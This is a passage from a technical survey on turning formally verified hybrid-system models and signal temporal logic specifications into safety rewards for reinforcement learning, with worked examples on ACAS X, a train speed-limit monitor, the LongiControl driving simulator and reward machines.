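*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between tools. Some handle large systems but only simple kinds of motion, while others handle complicated motion over short periods but struggle when there is no time limit. For example, at a 2025 competition for such tools, a benchmark on predator and prey populations covered 3.64 units of time. A dL proof about similar populations can cover all future time and leave growth rates as symbols, but someone has to find the proof. For one of the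 paper's examples, the cooling system of a nuclear power plant, that took a human expert three days.

For a reward, the time limit matters less if episodes are short, and training may need only a numerical answer for one particular train. The advantage of a symbolic theorem is that it has to be proved only once. It gives a formula like the one for *S*, which a computer can evaluate millions of times with very little computation.

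### Grading a collision-avoidance system

That advantage made it possible to grade ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose decisions come from computer optimisation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it as the successor to TCAS, which has warned pilots of impending collisions for decades. ACAS X gives only vertical instructions, called advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

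Its designers modelled how likely the two aircraft are to climb, descend or turn. They gave near collisions a large negative score and advisories a small negative score, because needless alarms disturb pilots. A computer then calculated the expected score of each advisory in each situation and stored the results in a huge table. Like reinforcement learning, this method aims for the highest expected score.

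In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) built a separate model of the encounter in dL. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed. The aircraft with ACAS X also flies straight when seen from above, but its pilot can change its vertical speed. After a possible delay, the pilot must move towards the advised vertical speed with at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, or a third for the most urgent advisories. A near collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

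For each advisory, the team worked out a safe region, the set of situations in which following it can never lead to a near collision. After "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", for instance, a pilot who complies with the least possible effort flies a parabola and then a straight line. Every other compliant pilot flies on or above that path, so an intruder that always stays far enough below it can't have a near collision with any of them. The team proved in KeYmaera X that no near collision occurs in the model as long as the system only issues advisories within their safe regions.

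The natural formula for a safe region contains "for all times", which suits a proof but is slow to evaluate. Jeannin and colleagues therefore wrote a second version using only inequalities and proved the two equivalent. Transferring the safety proof between the two models took manual work, which *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) replaces with proved transformations. A computer could use the second version to check an entry in the ACAS X table without simulating any flight. An entry counted as a counterexample if its advisory failed the test but another advisory would have passed.

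| Version of the table | Test | Situations checked | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 12 | Advisory safe if followed forever; head-on encounters only | 4.46 million | 32,782 |
| Run 13 | Advisory safe if followed forever; pilot reacts after 3 seconds | 649 billion | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| Run 13 | Advisory safe, or a later one can still correct it | 649 billion | 32 million to 899 million, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration |

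The 2.3 per cent figure comes from *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), which first published the run 12 check. The check gave every table entry equal weight, and the table has more entries for dangerous situations, so the figure doesn't measure how often ACAS X would fail in flight. The other 97.7 per cent include situations in which no advisory could pass, so they aren't all safe. The denominator is also uncertain. The 2016 paper limits this test to about 196 billion situations in which the system had previously been silent, and still finds around 15 billion counterexamples, or nearly 8 per cent.

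The ACAS X designers objected that the test was too strict. Their system often starts with a mild advisory, or none, and strengthens it only if the danger grows. Jeannin and colleagues responded with the weaker test in the last row of the table, which cut the number of counterexamples by at least 94 per cent. The first specification was wrong for this purpose, and a controller trained on it would have learned to alarm pilots too early.

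Some advisories were nevertheless clearly bad in the model. In one case, the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 600 feet higher, 4,000 feet away and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither pilot acts, the aircraft pass about 560 feet apart vertically. ACAS X advises "do not climb", the pilot levels off, and the aircraft pass about 30 feet apart unless a later advisory intervenes. The designers had already found this problem through simulation. A similar case revealed poor estimates of the time until the aircraft meet, and the designers set out to improve them.

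Another case fails even the weaker test. Both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster. ACAS X issues an advisory to maintain the descent, although "Do not descend" would work at this point. Later, even the strongest descent it can advise is too slow to get clear, and it is too late to climb.

A good grade in this test doesn't guarantee that the real system is safe. Jeannin and colleagues checked only the points stored in the table, whereas the real system interpolates between them. They also assumed perfect sensors and left out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground. Their assumption that the intruder flies straight is particularly strong, since its pilot may also be trying to avoid a collision. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) relaxes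 this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. It uses differential game logic (dGL), the two-player version of dL, to prove when the first pilot can avoid a near collision whatever the intruder does within limits on its manoeuvres.

Jeannin and colleagues used the safe regions only to check the table after optimisation had produced it. In 2015 they were discussing with the designers how the regions could also influence which advisories the system gives. One option was to give any advisory outside its safe region a prohibitive penalty during optimisation, which would have made the proved model part of the reward. The alternatives were to replace unsafe advisories at the last moment or to lower their scores in flight. The team left open how large the penalty should be. If it were too small, the optimised table could still include some unsafe advisories in exchange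 for fewer alarms. A very large penalty would enforce the safe regions even where they are stricter than necessary, giving pilots more of the needless alarms that the designers wanted to avoid.

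## Turning a proved model into a reward

The team that checked ACAS X considered adding a penalty for unsafe advisories to the optimisation, but didn't specify its size. Qian and Mitsch built such a penalty for the train that approaches a lower speed limit, and trained agents with it. They use ModelPlex, a method implemented in KeYmaera X, to reduce the proved model to a formula that a program can check at every decision. They then convert the formula's true-or-false result into a safety margin for use in the reward. The margin is a number that is negative if the model doesn't allow the decision.

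### Deriving the controller monitor

A useful runtime check has to test the controller's decisions, because a check of the safety condition alone fails only after the system is already unsafe. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) explains this with a water tank that must not overflow. The controller sets the flow, at most one litre per second in or out, and sets it again within *ε* seconds. The safety condition is that the level *x* stays between 0 and the maximum *m*. By the time this check fails, the tank has already overflowed. Checking the proof's invariant doesn't help, because for this tank it is the same condition. Testing the decision means checking that the inflow chosen at level *x* is no more than (*m* − *x*)/*ε*, since a larger inflow could make the tank overflow before the controller sets the flow again.

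ModelPlex derives such checks from the model. It starts with the condition that some run of the model leads from the state before the controller's decision to the state after it. In dL, this condition is the formula ⟨*α*⟩(*x* = *x*⁺), where *x* stands for the variables that the program *α* changes and *x*⁺ for their values afterwards. If such a run exists, the safety proof applies to it, because the proof covers every run.

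Nobody can prove this formula in advance, since it is true for some decisions and false for others. ModelPlex starts the proof anyway and lets the theorem prover simplify the formula as far as it can. The conditions left over at the end are the monitor, and a program can check them later with actual numbers. For a controller monitor, the main simplifications are these:

- The loop becomes a single round, because the monitor will run once per round.
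- The differential equation drops out. The model lets it run for any length of time, including zero, so only its starting condition remains (*v* ≥ 0 for the train).
- Each choice becomes an "or", and each test becomes a condition.
- "*a* takes an arbitrary value" becomes "there is a number *a* such that...", and the agent's actual decision supplies the number.

For the train model, Qian and Mitsch obtain this formula:

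```
1      0 ≤ v ≤ vdes   and   −B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A   and   e − p > S
2  or  0 ≤ vdes ≤ v   and   −B ≤ a⁺ ≤ 0   and   e − p > S
3  or  0 ≤ v          and   a⁺ = −B       and   e − p ≤ S
```

Here *a*⁺ is the acceleration the agent has just chosen. Lines 1 and 2 contain the speed controller's options below and above cruising speed. In line 3, train protection orders full braking.

The formula has no loops, differential equations or quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"), so evaluating it takes only a few subtractions and comparisons. Mitsch and Platzer calculate with intervals that are sure to contain the exact values, so rounding errors can make the monitor stricter but can't make it accept a bad decision. Because each simplification is a proof step in KeYmaera X, they also avoid the mistakes people make when writing such checks by hand.

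An ordinary reward in reinforcement learning depends on the state before an action and the state that results from it. To use the monitor, Qian and Mitsch add a state in between, when the agent has chosen an acceleration but the vehicle has not yet moved. The safety part of the reward compares the first state with the intermediate one, so a program can calculate it before the vehicle moves. ModelPlex can also derive a model monitor, which checks the physical response, but this reward doesn't use one.

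### From true or false to a safety margin

True or false is a crude signal for training. If the formula requires full braking, then braking slightly too gently and accelerating at full power are both simply false, and the agent can't tell that one is nearly right. Qian and Mitsch therefore give every part of the formula a number:

| Part of the formula | Its number |
|---|---|
| *x* ≥ *y* or *x* > *y* | *x* − *y* |
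| *P* and *Q* | The smaller of the two numbers |
| *P* or *Q* | The larger of the two numbers |
| not *P* | The number for *P* with its sign reversed |
| *x* = *y* | −\|*x* − *y*\| |

These rules are adapted from temporal logic, where similar rules score whole recordings of a system's behaviour. Using the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or" is standard; *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021), for example, does this to shape rewards.

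Equalities cause a problem because their number is at best 0. In line 3, full braking satisfies *a*⁺ = −*B*, so this part contributes 0. The minimum for the line could then never exceed 0, and the agent would learn nothing about how comfortably the train met the other conditions. Qian and Mitsch therefore leave an equality out of an "and" when it holds, and use only the equality's number when it fails.

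They prove that the result preserves the monitor's verdict. The formula is true if the safety margin is positive and false if it is negative. If the margin is exactly zero, the formula can be true or false when it mixes strict comparisons (>) with weak ones (≥), as the train formula does. With only weak comparisons, the formula is true exactly when the margin is zero or more. The lemma covers only the margin's sign, but an agent in training also responds to its size.

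### A train 60 metres from the new limit

Suppose the train is travelling at *v* = 22 metres per second, just under the current limit of 22.2 (80 km/h). In 60 metres the limit drops to *d* = 11 (about 40 km/h). As in the simulated vehicle, *A* and *B* are 3 metres per second squared and the agent decides every 0.1 seconds. Then

*S* = (22² − 11²)/6 + 2 × (0.015 + 2.2) = 60.5 + 4.43 ≈ 64.9 metres

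The remaining 60 metres are less than *S*, so lines 1 and 2 are false and the monitor allows only full braking. The margins are:

| Decision | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Safety margin (largest of the three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full power (*a*⁺ = 3) | −4.9 | −4.9 | −6 | −4.9 |
| Coasting (*a*⁺ = 0) | −4.9 | −4.9 | −3 | −3 |
| Braking at 2 (*a*⁺ = −2) | −4.9 | −4.9 | −1 | −1 |
| Full braking (*a*⁺ = −3) | −4.9 | −4.9 | +4.9 | +4.9 |

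The signs are right, and harder braking never scores worse. But the −4.9 in lines 1 and 2 is a distance, the 4.9 metres by which the train is too close for any other choice. The −3 for coasting is an acceleration, the 3 metres per second squared by which the agent brakes less than it should. Taking the larger of the two means comparing metres with metres per second squared. If the distance were in kilometres, the value in line 1 for coasting would be −0.0049. That would be the largest of the three numbers and so the safety margin, making the penalty for the same decision about 600 times smaller. The lemma would still hold, because no sign would change.

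The mix of units also hides some differences between decisions. Any acceleration between about 1.9 and 3 scores −4.9, because the largest number then comes from lines 1 and 2 and doesn't depend on the acceleration. An agent at full power therefore scores no better if it eases off slightly.

Rewards that engineers write directly can have the same problem. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) trains a simulated vehicle on a reward that is the smallest of several margins. One is the distance to the edge of the track, and the others concern the vehicle's speed and how fast it turns. That reward covers only immediate safety, so the learning algorithm has to work out which situations will lead to danger later, using a modified update rule that tracks the worst future margin instead of adding up rewards. In Qian and Mitsch's method, the formula for *S* already accounts for later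 danger.

### Braking too late can still score well

The train in the example is already slightly too close to the sign. Slowing from 22 to 11 metres per second takes 60.5 metres at full braking, and only 60 remain. Full braking scores +4.9, but the train still passes the sign about half a kilometre per hour above *d*.

The error is larger when the train is closer to the sign. With 20 metres to go at the same speed, full braking scores +22, although the train will pass the sign at about 69 km/h. The score rises because line 3 applies when the distance is *less* than *S*, so the condition holds by a wider margin the later the train brakes. The monitor allows full braking here because the model's controller would also brake fully.

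Mitsch and Platzer's correctness theorem for controller monitors assumes that the invariant holds before the decision, meaning that the train can still brake in time. The model monitor checks this assumption. A positive margin shows that the proof allows the decision, but the train is safe only if it was also safe beforehand.

The reward therefore has to penalise the agent earlier, while the train can still brake in time. At 22 metres per second the train covers 2.2 metres between decisions, so it passes from 64.9 to 60.5 metres in about two decisions. An agent that coasts through both gets two penalties. If it then brakes fully, it gets no more penalties from the monitor before the sign, however fast the train passes the sign.

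### Combining the margin with the task reward

The agent also needs a task reward, for example for driving fast and saving energy. Adding the safety margin directly to this reward would make the agent too cautious. Suppose the vehicle is driving at 15 metres per second, well below the limit and far from the next one. By the rules above, coasting scores +3 and full power scores 0, because full power is at the very edge of the permitted range. The agent would get three extra points per decision for not accelerating, even though accelerating is safe.

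Qian and Mitsch's main design, the logical constraint reward, avoids this by ignoring positive margins:

- If the monitor allows the decision, the agent receives the task reward.
- If not, it receives the task reward plus the safety margin, which is then normally negative.

They also subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every violation when the task reward consists only of penalties. This amount is at least as large as the worst task penalty, because otherwise a slight violation could bring a smaller penalty than driving slowly for a moment.

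Scaling functions correct the size of the penalties. They may stretch or shrink a margin but must keep its sign. One such function cubes negative margins. In the train example, this changes the penalty for coasting from −3 to −27 and leaves the penalty for braking at 2 at −1, but it shrinks the penalty for braking at 2.5 from −0.5 to −0.125. Other functions reward the agent for driving close to a limit, or for staying a chosen distance below it.

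An engineer can also scale individual parts of the formula, so that speeding counts for more than, say, braking harder than the model assumes, which violates the monitor but is harmless. For speeding, Qian and Mitsch take the cube root of excess speeds below 1 metre per second and the cube of larger ones, which increases the penalty in both cases.

The maximum can weaken this effect. If a vehicle is 2 metres per second over the limit and accelerating at full power far from the next sign, line 1 scores −2 and line 2 scores −3, so the margin is −2. Scaling changes line 1 to −8, but line 2 is now the maximum, so the total penalty rises only from 2 to 3. To set the penalties sensibly, an engineer has to work through such cases or try them out, and the safety proof doesn't help with this.

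A third design, potential-based shaping, comes from earlier research on reinforcement learning. The agent receives an extra reward for each change in a quantity called the potential, here the safety margin of its latest decision:

*extra reward = γ × (new margin) − (previous margin)*

With *γ* = 1, an agent whose margin drops from +3 to −3 loses six points and gets them back when the margin returns to +3. Over a whole journey, these changes cancel except for the difference between the first and last margins. Under suitable conditions, the extra reward therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, though the agent may find it sooner. This prevents unwanted side effects on the task, but it also limits what the method can do for safety, because the best policy still speeds if the original reward favours speeding.

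### The driving experiment

Qian and Mitsch tested these rewards in LongiControl, a simulator in which an agent controls the speed of an electric car on a single-lane road. According to Dohmen, Liessner and colleagues, in *LongiControl*, the agent can see the next two speed limits once they are within 150 metres. Its reward consists of four penalties:

| Penalty for | Calculation at each step | Weight |
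|---|---|---|
| Deviating from the speed limit | Difference between speed and limit, divided by the limit | 1 |
| Energy use | Estimate from a neural network trained on measurements of an electric car | 0.5 |
| Jerky driving | Change in acceleration, divided by the length of the step | 1 |
| Speeding | 1 if the car is above the limit, otherwise 0 | 1 |

The speeding penalty is essential. When Dohmen and colleagues trained an agent with only the first penalty, it broke the speed limits, because driving 5 km/h too fast drew the same penalty as driving 5 km/h too slowly. Once they added the speeding penalty, the agent obeyed the limits. But that penalty starts only when the car is already too fast, and it doesn't grow as the car goes faster.

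Qian and Mitsch kept the first three penalties as the task reward and replaced the fourth with a reward from the train model. The speed limit on their route was 50 km/h for the first 250 metres, 80 up to 500 metres, 40 up to 750 metres and 50 after that. To apply the formula, they had to connect its symbols to the simulator. In Configuration 1, the cruising speed *vdes* is the current limit, *d* is the next limit, and *e* is the place where the next limit begins. The agent therefore has to slow down before it reaches a lower limit. Configuration 2 connects the symbols in a deliberately odd way.

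| Reward for safety | Configuration | Epochs until the reward levelled off | Driving after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongiControl's own speeding penalty (baseline) | None | 3,000 | Most aggressive; highest score on LongiControl's original reward |
| Logical constraint reward | 1 | 1,250 | Some agents kept to the limits with room to spare; others broke them where the next limit was lower |
| Logical constraint reward | 2 | 1,750 | No monitor violations |
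| Logical constraint reward with scaling | 2 | 3,000 | Violated the monitor on entering the 40 km/h zone |
| Potential-based shaping | 2 | 2,250 | No monitor violations |

The logical constraint reward with Configuration 1 levelled off in less than half as many epochs (rounds of training) as the baseline. Qian and Mitsch count this as an advantage, but they also used different learning rates, 0.0001 for the baseline and 0.00001 for the others, so the same error changed the baseline's network about ten times as much. A smaller learning rate usually slows training, which if anything makes the result more impressive. But a reward can also level off early because the agent is stuck with a mediocre way of driving.

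All the new agents scored lower than the baseline on LongiControl's original reward. Qian and Mitsch attribute this to more cautious driving, since their agents generally stayed further below the limit, which the original reward penalises. The baseline also had an advantage because it was the only agent trained on that reward.

Qian and Mitsch conclude that the new rewards "generally maintain" the level of safety reached with hand-tuned ones. They don't report how many agents broke the speed limit with Configuration 1. The experiment therefore shows that a proved model can replace a hand-written speeding penalty, but not that the resulting agent drives more safely.

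The formula suggests one reason for the violations. Once the car has passed a sign, the new limit becomes *vdes*, and line 2 of the monitor allows a car above *vdes* to keep its speed. A car that enters the 40 km/h zone at 60 can continue at 60 for most of the zone without a safety penalty. Under the original penalty, it would have lost one point at every step. This gap doesn't matter in the formal model, because train protection has already slowed the train before the sign. But a learning agent that brakes too late ends up in a situation that the proof rules out, where the monitor is a poor guide.

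The result for potential-based shaping is also hard to interpret. Since Qian and Mitsch had removed the speeding penalty, the theorem about the best policy predicts an agent that drives as if it had no safety reward. But the theorem requires the *γ* in the extra reward to match the rate at which training discounts later rewards. Qian and Mitsch set *γ* to 1 but otherwise used LongiControl's standard settings, which discount by a factor of 0.99 per step. The changes in margin then don't quite cancel, and the agent in effect receives a reward equal to 1 per cent of its safety margin at every decision. For coasting in the train example, that is a penalty of 0.03.

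### A deliberately odd connection

Qian and Mitsch designed Configuration 2 to show that the formal model influences what an agent learns. They set *d* to the *current* speed limit and *e* to the place where that limit ends, so the agent had to meet each limit by the end of its zone instead of the beginning. They chose this because it works against LongiControl's first penalty, which favours driving at the limit throughout.

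The effect was clearest with scaling that emphasised speed. The agent tended to reach 80 km/h at the end of the 80 km/h zone, where the limit drops to 40, and then violated the monitor as it entered the next zone. With the other two rewards, the agents never violated the monitor, but they may still have broken the speed limits, because in this configuration a car can enter the 40 km/h zone too fast and satisfy the monitor if it slows down before the zone ends.

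The proof was valid in both configurations, because it holds for any positive *d* and any position *e*. Qian and Mitsch made the odd connection on purpose, but a programmer who picked the wrong entry from the simulator's list of limits could produce the same reward by accident. The mistake would be hard to spot in the training curve, because the agent's reward rises and levels off as usual.

The connection can also be wrong in less obvious ways. For example, the formula assumes that the car can always brake at exactly 3 metres per second squared, but Dohmen and colleagues describe a car whose maximum braking depends on its speed. If that maximum is below 3 metres per second squared at some speed, the agent can't satisfy line 3 at that speed and receives a penalty even for braking as hard as it can.

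### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

The agent maximises its total reward, so it accepts a penalty if it gains more elsewhere. In the experiment, the agent lost at least one point per decision for a violation. It loses 0.1 points per decision, or one point per second, by driving 10 per cent below the limit. A single slight violation therefore increases its total reward if it saves the agent much more than a second of such driving. The fixed amount that Qian and Mitsch subtract for a violation is large compared with the reward at stake in one step of the task, but a journey has hundreds of steps, so the gains over many of them can outweigh it.

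A larger penalty makes such trades less attractive. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that some finite penalty is always enough to make the best policy safe, and that any larger one works too. This is the strongest argument for putting safety in the reward, because a designer doesn't have to find the exact value and can set the penalty too high without harming the best policy. Massiani and colleagues add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to calculate, so a designer can't easily tell whether a given one is large enough.

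Even a large enough penalty for breaking safety rules guarantees only that the best policy is safe, and training usually finds a policy that is good but not the best. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) tested penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 on five simulated tasks, including an oil pump and a car that follows another car. It repeated each training run ten times and tested every agent on 1,000 runs. Higher penalties made the agents safer but did not guarantee safety. Agents trained with low penalties did best on the task itself but broke the safety rules.

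One of the tasks was to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it. The agent lost one point for each hit and 1,000 points if the ball came to rest. It learned to use only about 48 hits in two minutes, but its strategy was still not safe. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that adjusting the reward isn't enough to enforce safety, and they use a shield instead. Qian and Mitsch also recommend adding a shield for the agents that still broke the speed limit.

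Large penalties can also encourage an agent to fail early if a violation ends the episode, because failing may spare it many later penalties. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem and adds rewards to counter it. Qian and Mitsch prevented it more simply, by letting every episode continue after a violation.

### Rewards for progress

A train standing still satisfies the monitor, so the agent needs another incentive to drive. In the experiment, that incentive was LongiControl's hand-written penalty for deviating from the speed limit. Mitsch would like to derive it from a liveness proof instead, by rewarding the agent for reaching the goal faster than the proof requires.

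Suppose a station is 1,000 metres away, and a liveness proof shows that the train can always maintain at least 5 metres per second until it arrives. If the agent makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, the train can get at least 0.5 metres closer with each decision, so it can arrive within 2,000 decisions, or 200 seconds. The reward for each decision could be the distance covered since the last one, in metres, minus 0.5. The agent would receive 0.8 for travelling at 13 metres per second and −0.5 for standing still.

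Such a reward is hard to exploit. If the agent needs *n* decisions to reach the station, its rewards add up to 1,000 − 0.5*n*, whatever it does on the way, so it can raise the total only by arriving in fewer decisions. Rolling back and covering the same stretch again gains nothing, because the agent loses as many points going back as it earned going forward.

But this also encourages the agent to brake as late as possible, so the designer still has to weigh points for progress against penalties for unsafe decisions. Neither the liveness proof nor the safety proof determines how to weigh them.

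Some liveness proofs contain a finite plan, a fixed series of decisions that leads to the goal. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Reinforcement Learning*, Mitsch suggests that the agent first learn to imitate this plan and then improve on it through reinforcement learning. This could help most where an untrained agent would almost never reach the goal by chance and so would have little to learn from.

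Proving liveness takes more assumptions for a vehicle in traffic than for the train. In one of Mitsch's examples, a car has to cross an intersection with cross-traffic. If the other cars can keep coming forever, no safe controller can guarantee that the car gets across, so the proof has to assume that a large enough gap will eventually appear. The progress reward then depends on that assumption, so if real gaps are shorter or rarer than in the model, a car that correctly waits falls behind the proof's schedule and loses reward.

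## Rewards from temporal-logic scores of recorded behaviour

Qian and Mitsch's reward depends on a proved model of the vehicle. A designer without such a model can let the vehicle drive, record what happens and score the recording against a specification, usually written in signal temporal logic (STL). *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) proposed a related logic for this purpose, arguing that robots can exploit imperfect hand-written rewards. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) gave the same reason for using STL on a simulated robot arm and a car's adaptive cruise control.

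### How STL scores a recording

STL formulas start from simple conditions on measured quantities, such as "the speed is at most 11 metres per second". "And", "or" and "not" combine these conditions, and three operators add time:

- "Always P" between two times means that P holds at every moment in that interval.
- "Eventually P" means that P holds at one moment in the interval or more.
- "P until Q" means that Q holds at some moment in the interval and that P holds at every moment up to then.

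Each formula also has a robustness score, which is a safety margin for a whole recording. The score is positive if the recording satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. For the speed condition above, the score at any moment is 11 minus the speed. The score of an "and" formula is the smaller of its two parts' scores, and the score of an "or" formula is the larger, as in Qian and Mitsch's margin. "Always" works like a long "and", so its score is the minimum over the interval, while the score for "eventually" is the maximum.

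Suppose a recorder logs a train's speed every 10 seconds as the train enters a station, stops and leaves. The speed limit is 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h).

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Score for "at most 11" | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 5 | −1 |
| Score for "at most 2" | −6 | −8 | −7 | −4 | −1 | 2 | −4 | −10 |

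Three formulas give three different results:

| Formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always at most 11, from 0 to 70 seconds | Smallest number in the "at most 11" row | −1 |
| Eventually at most 2, from 30 to 60 seconds | Largest of −4, −1, 2 and −4 | +2 |
| At most 11 until at most 2, from 30 to 60 seconds | At 50 seconds, the smaller of 2 (for slowing down) and 1 (the lowest "at most 11" score so far) | +1 |

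The train breaks the first formula by speeding as it leaves. It satisfies the third because that formula's speed limit applies only until the train has slowed down.

### What happened and what must follow

The calculation needs only a list of numbers, which can come from a simulator or from sensors on a real train. It does not use a braking rate or an equation of motion. A controller monitor, by contrast, accepts or rejects an action based on the consequences that follow from it in the model.

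The difference matters when the model is wrong. On wet leaves, the train in the earlier example needs 500 metres to stop but has only 300. The controller monitor, which relies on the model's braking rate, still accepts the decision to brake now. The recording shows the train stopping 200 metres past the signal, so "always stay before the signal" scores −200.

But the train had to pass the signal to produce that score, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Unlike a theorem, a good score also covers only one run. If the recording comes from a simulator, the simulator's equations take the place of the formal model, and an error in them, such as a wrong braking rate, can make the score wrong.

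### Scores that depend on the past

With an STL reward, the current state often doesn't contain everything the agent needs to choose well, although most reinforcement learning methods assume it does. At 60 seconds, the train in the table is moving at 6 metres per second. It should carry on if it has already stopped at the platform and brake if it hasn't, but its speed is the same in both cases.

One remedy is to also give the agent its past measurements, but these add hundreds of inputs over a long episode. A reward machine is more compact. It is a small diagram of stages, such as "not yet stopped" and "stopped", in which certain events lead from one stage to the next and each step has its own reward. The agent observes the current stage along with the usual measurements.

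*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses STL formulas to define the events in a reward machine. In one test, an agent in a grid world had to pick up a key and then open a door. On a 12-by-12 grid, agents with the reward machine earned 0.98 on average and needed 27 steps. Agents with the standard reward, which is given only for opening the door, averaged 0.20 and 926 steps. Each kind of agent had five training runs. The standard agents' average and spread are what one success and four complete failures would give, so the reward machine mainly made success reliable.

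A person still has to choose the reward for each stage. In a second test, a cart balancing a pole had to visit region A and then stay in region B. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some agents stopped at A and collected about 800 points per episode, although completing the task earned about 3,000. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues then wrote an STL formula that defined being stuck as spending 300 successive steps on A's side of the track, and ended the episode whenever the formula held. With this change, all ten training runs reached about 3,000 points.

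Simple stages can't express a deadline such as "return within 30 steps". In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) add clocks, so each event with a deadline starts its own timer. They prove that an agent with the highest possible total reward satisfies the formula with probability 1.

The tests used five simulated machines, including robot arms and a robotic hand. Each had to move a point past +3, then past −3, without leaving the range from −6 to 6. A harder version also required a return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit. The competing agents received the robustness score as their reward. They either took the last 5, 50 or 500 measurements as input or used a neural network with its own memory.

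Without the deadline, agents with the reward machine quickly learned to satisfy the formula every time, and agents without it matched them on only one of the five machines. With the deadline, the agents without it did much worse, while those with it stayed at or near the optimum. The two groups differed in both memory and reward, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more. But episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so the agents with 500 measurements could see the whole history and still had difficulty. The reward machine held at most 50 entries in this test, and the method treats any obligation beyond that limit as violated.

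Bozkurt and colleagues also object to maximising the average robustness score. Suppose one policy scores +10 in one run out of five and −1 in the other four, while another scores +1 every time. The first has the higher average, 1.2 against 1, but violates the specification in 80 per cent of its runs. They therefore design their reward to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

The method in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) needs no memory beyond a clock. Before training, a program computes a spatiotemporal tube, which gives a permitted region for each moment. Any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the temporal-logic formula. The agent receives more reward the closer it is to the middle of the current region, and a penalty when it is outside.

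They tried this on three simulated systems:

| System | Task | Time to compute the tube | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | Stay in one region from 15 to 20 seconds, reach another between 33 and 35, avoid obstacles | About 1 minute | About 1 hour |
| Cart with a pole | Swing the pole upright within 5 seconds, then hold two positions at set times | About 25 seconds | About 15 minutes |
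| Spacecraft | Pass through one of two regions, then reach a goal, avoiding an obstacle | 0.91 seconds | About 15 minutes |

An earlier tube-based controller for the spacecraft needed no training but required more torque than the actuators could supply. The learned controller stayed within the 700 newton metre limit. Jagabathula and colleagues compare the other methods by their features and give no success rates.

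The cart briefly left its tube while it was supposed to hold the first position, and the paper states that the method gives no hard safety guarantee. The reward may contribute to such exits because, for a box-shaped tube, it adds up the margins for the separate quantities, so a well-balanced pole can offset a badly placed cart. The definition of a tube also leaves out the machine's dynamics, so a valid tube may require a movement that the machine can't perform.

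### One requirement can hide the others

Taking the minimum causes the opposite problem, because the agent gets feedback only on the requirement that currently scores worst, however many there are. If the first two formulas for the train are joined by "and", speeding makes the score −1, and a better stop at the platform doesn't change it. Mixed units can also distort the comparison between requirements, as in Qian and Mitsch's margin.

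*HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) divides the requirements into safety, target and comfort. For a car on a track, these might be avoiding the walls, completing a lap and steering smoothly. Safety scores 1 or 0, and the others score between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the target score by the safety score, and each comfort score by both, then adds the results to the safety score. A car about to finish its lap therefore gets more credit for smooth steering than one that has just started, and a car that hits a wall gets none. The agent receives a reward for each change in this total (potential-based shaping), plus a basic reward for reaching the target.

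They compared this with the expert-written reward for each task and with their own implementation of the 2016 method, which uses the robustness score of the whole specification. They ran 500 test episodes per task. The table gives the percentage of episodes that were safe, then the percentage that were safe and reached the target.

| Task | Robustness of the whole specification | HPRS | Expert-written reward |
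|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot walking to a goal | 99 / 0 | 99 / 74 | 99 / 99 |
| Two-legged robot on rough ground | 98 / 0 | 85 / 85 | 84 / 29 |
| Lunar lander with an obstacle | 92 / 0 | 91 / 91 | 98 / 72 |
| Car driving a lap | 38 / 32 | 97 / 73 | 74 / 74 |

On five of the eight tasks, agents trained on the plain robustness score never reached the target safely. Many learned to stay safe without doing anything useful. HPRS worked far better, although the expert-written reward still worked clearly better on the humanoid. A policy trained with HPRS also drove a real one-tenth-scale car for a full lap. Its training simulator randomly varied the steering, speed and sensor noise.

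Berducci and colleagues prove that their shaping leaves the best policy for the basic reward unchanged. That reward doesn't include comfort, so the comfort requirements shouldn't affect the best policy, but they clearly affected the trained policies. On flat ground, the two-legged robot kept its body at a comfortable angle 80 per cent of the time with the comfort requirements and 33 per cent without them.

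One possible reason is that training stops short of the best policy. Another is that the proof for HPRS assumes no discounting, but training for this robot used a discount factor of 0.99. The same mismatch affected Qian and Mitsch's shaping experiment.

### Scores that arrive late

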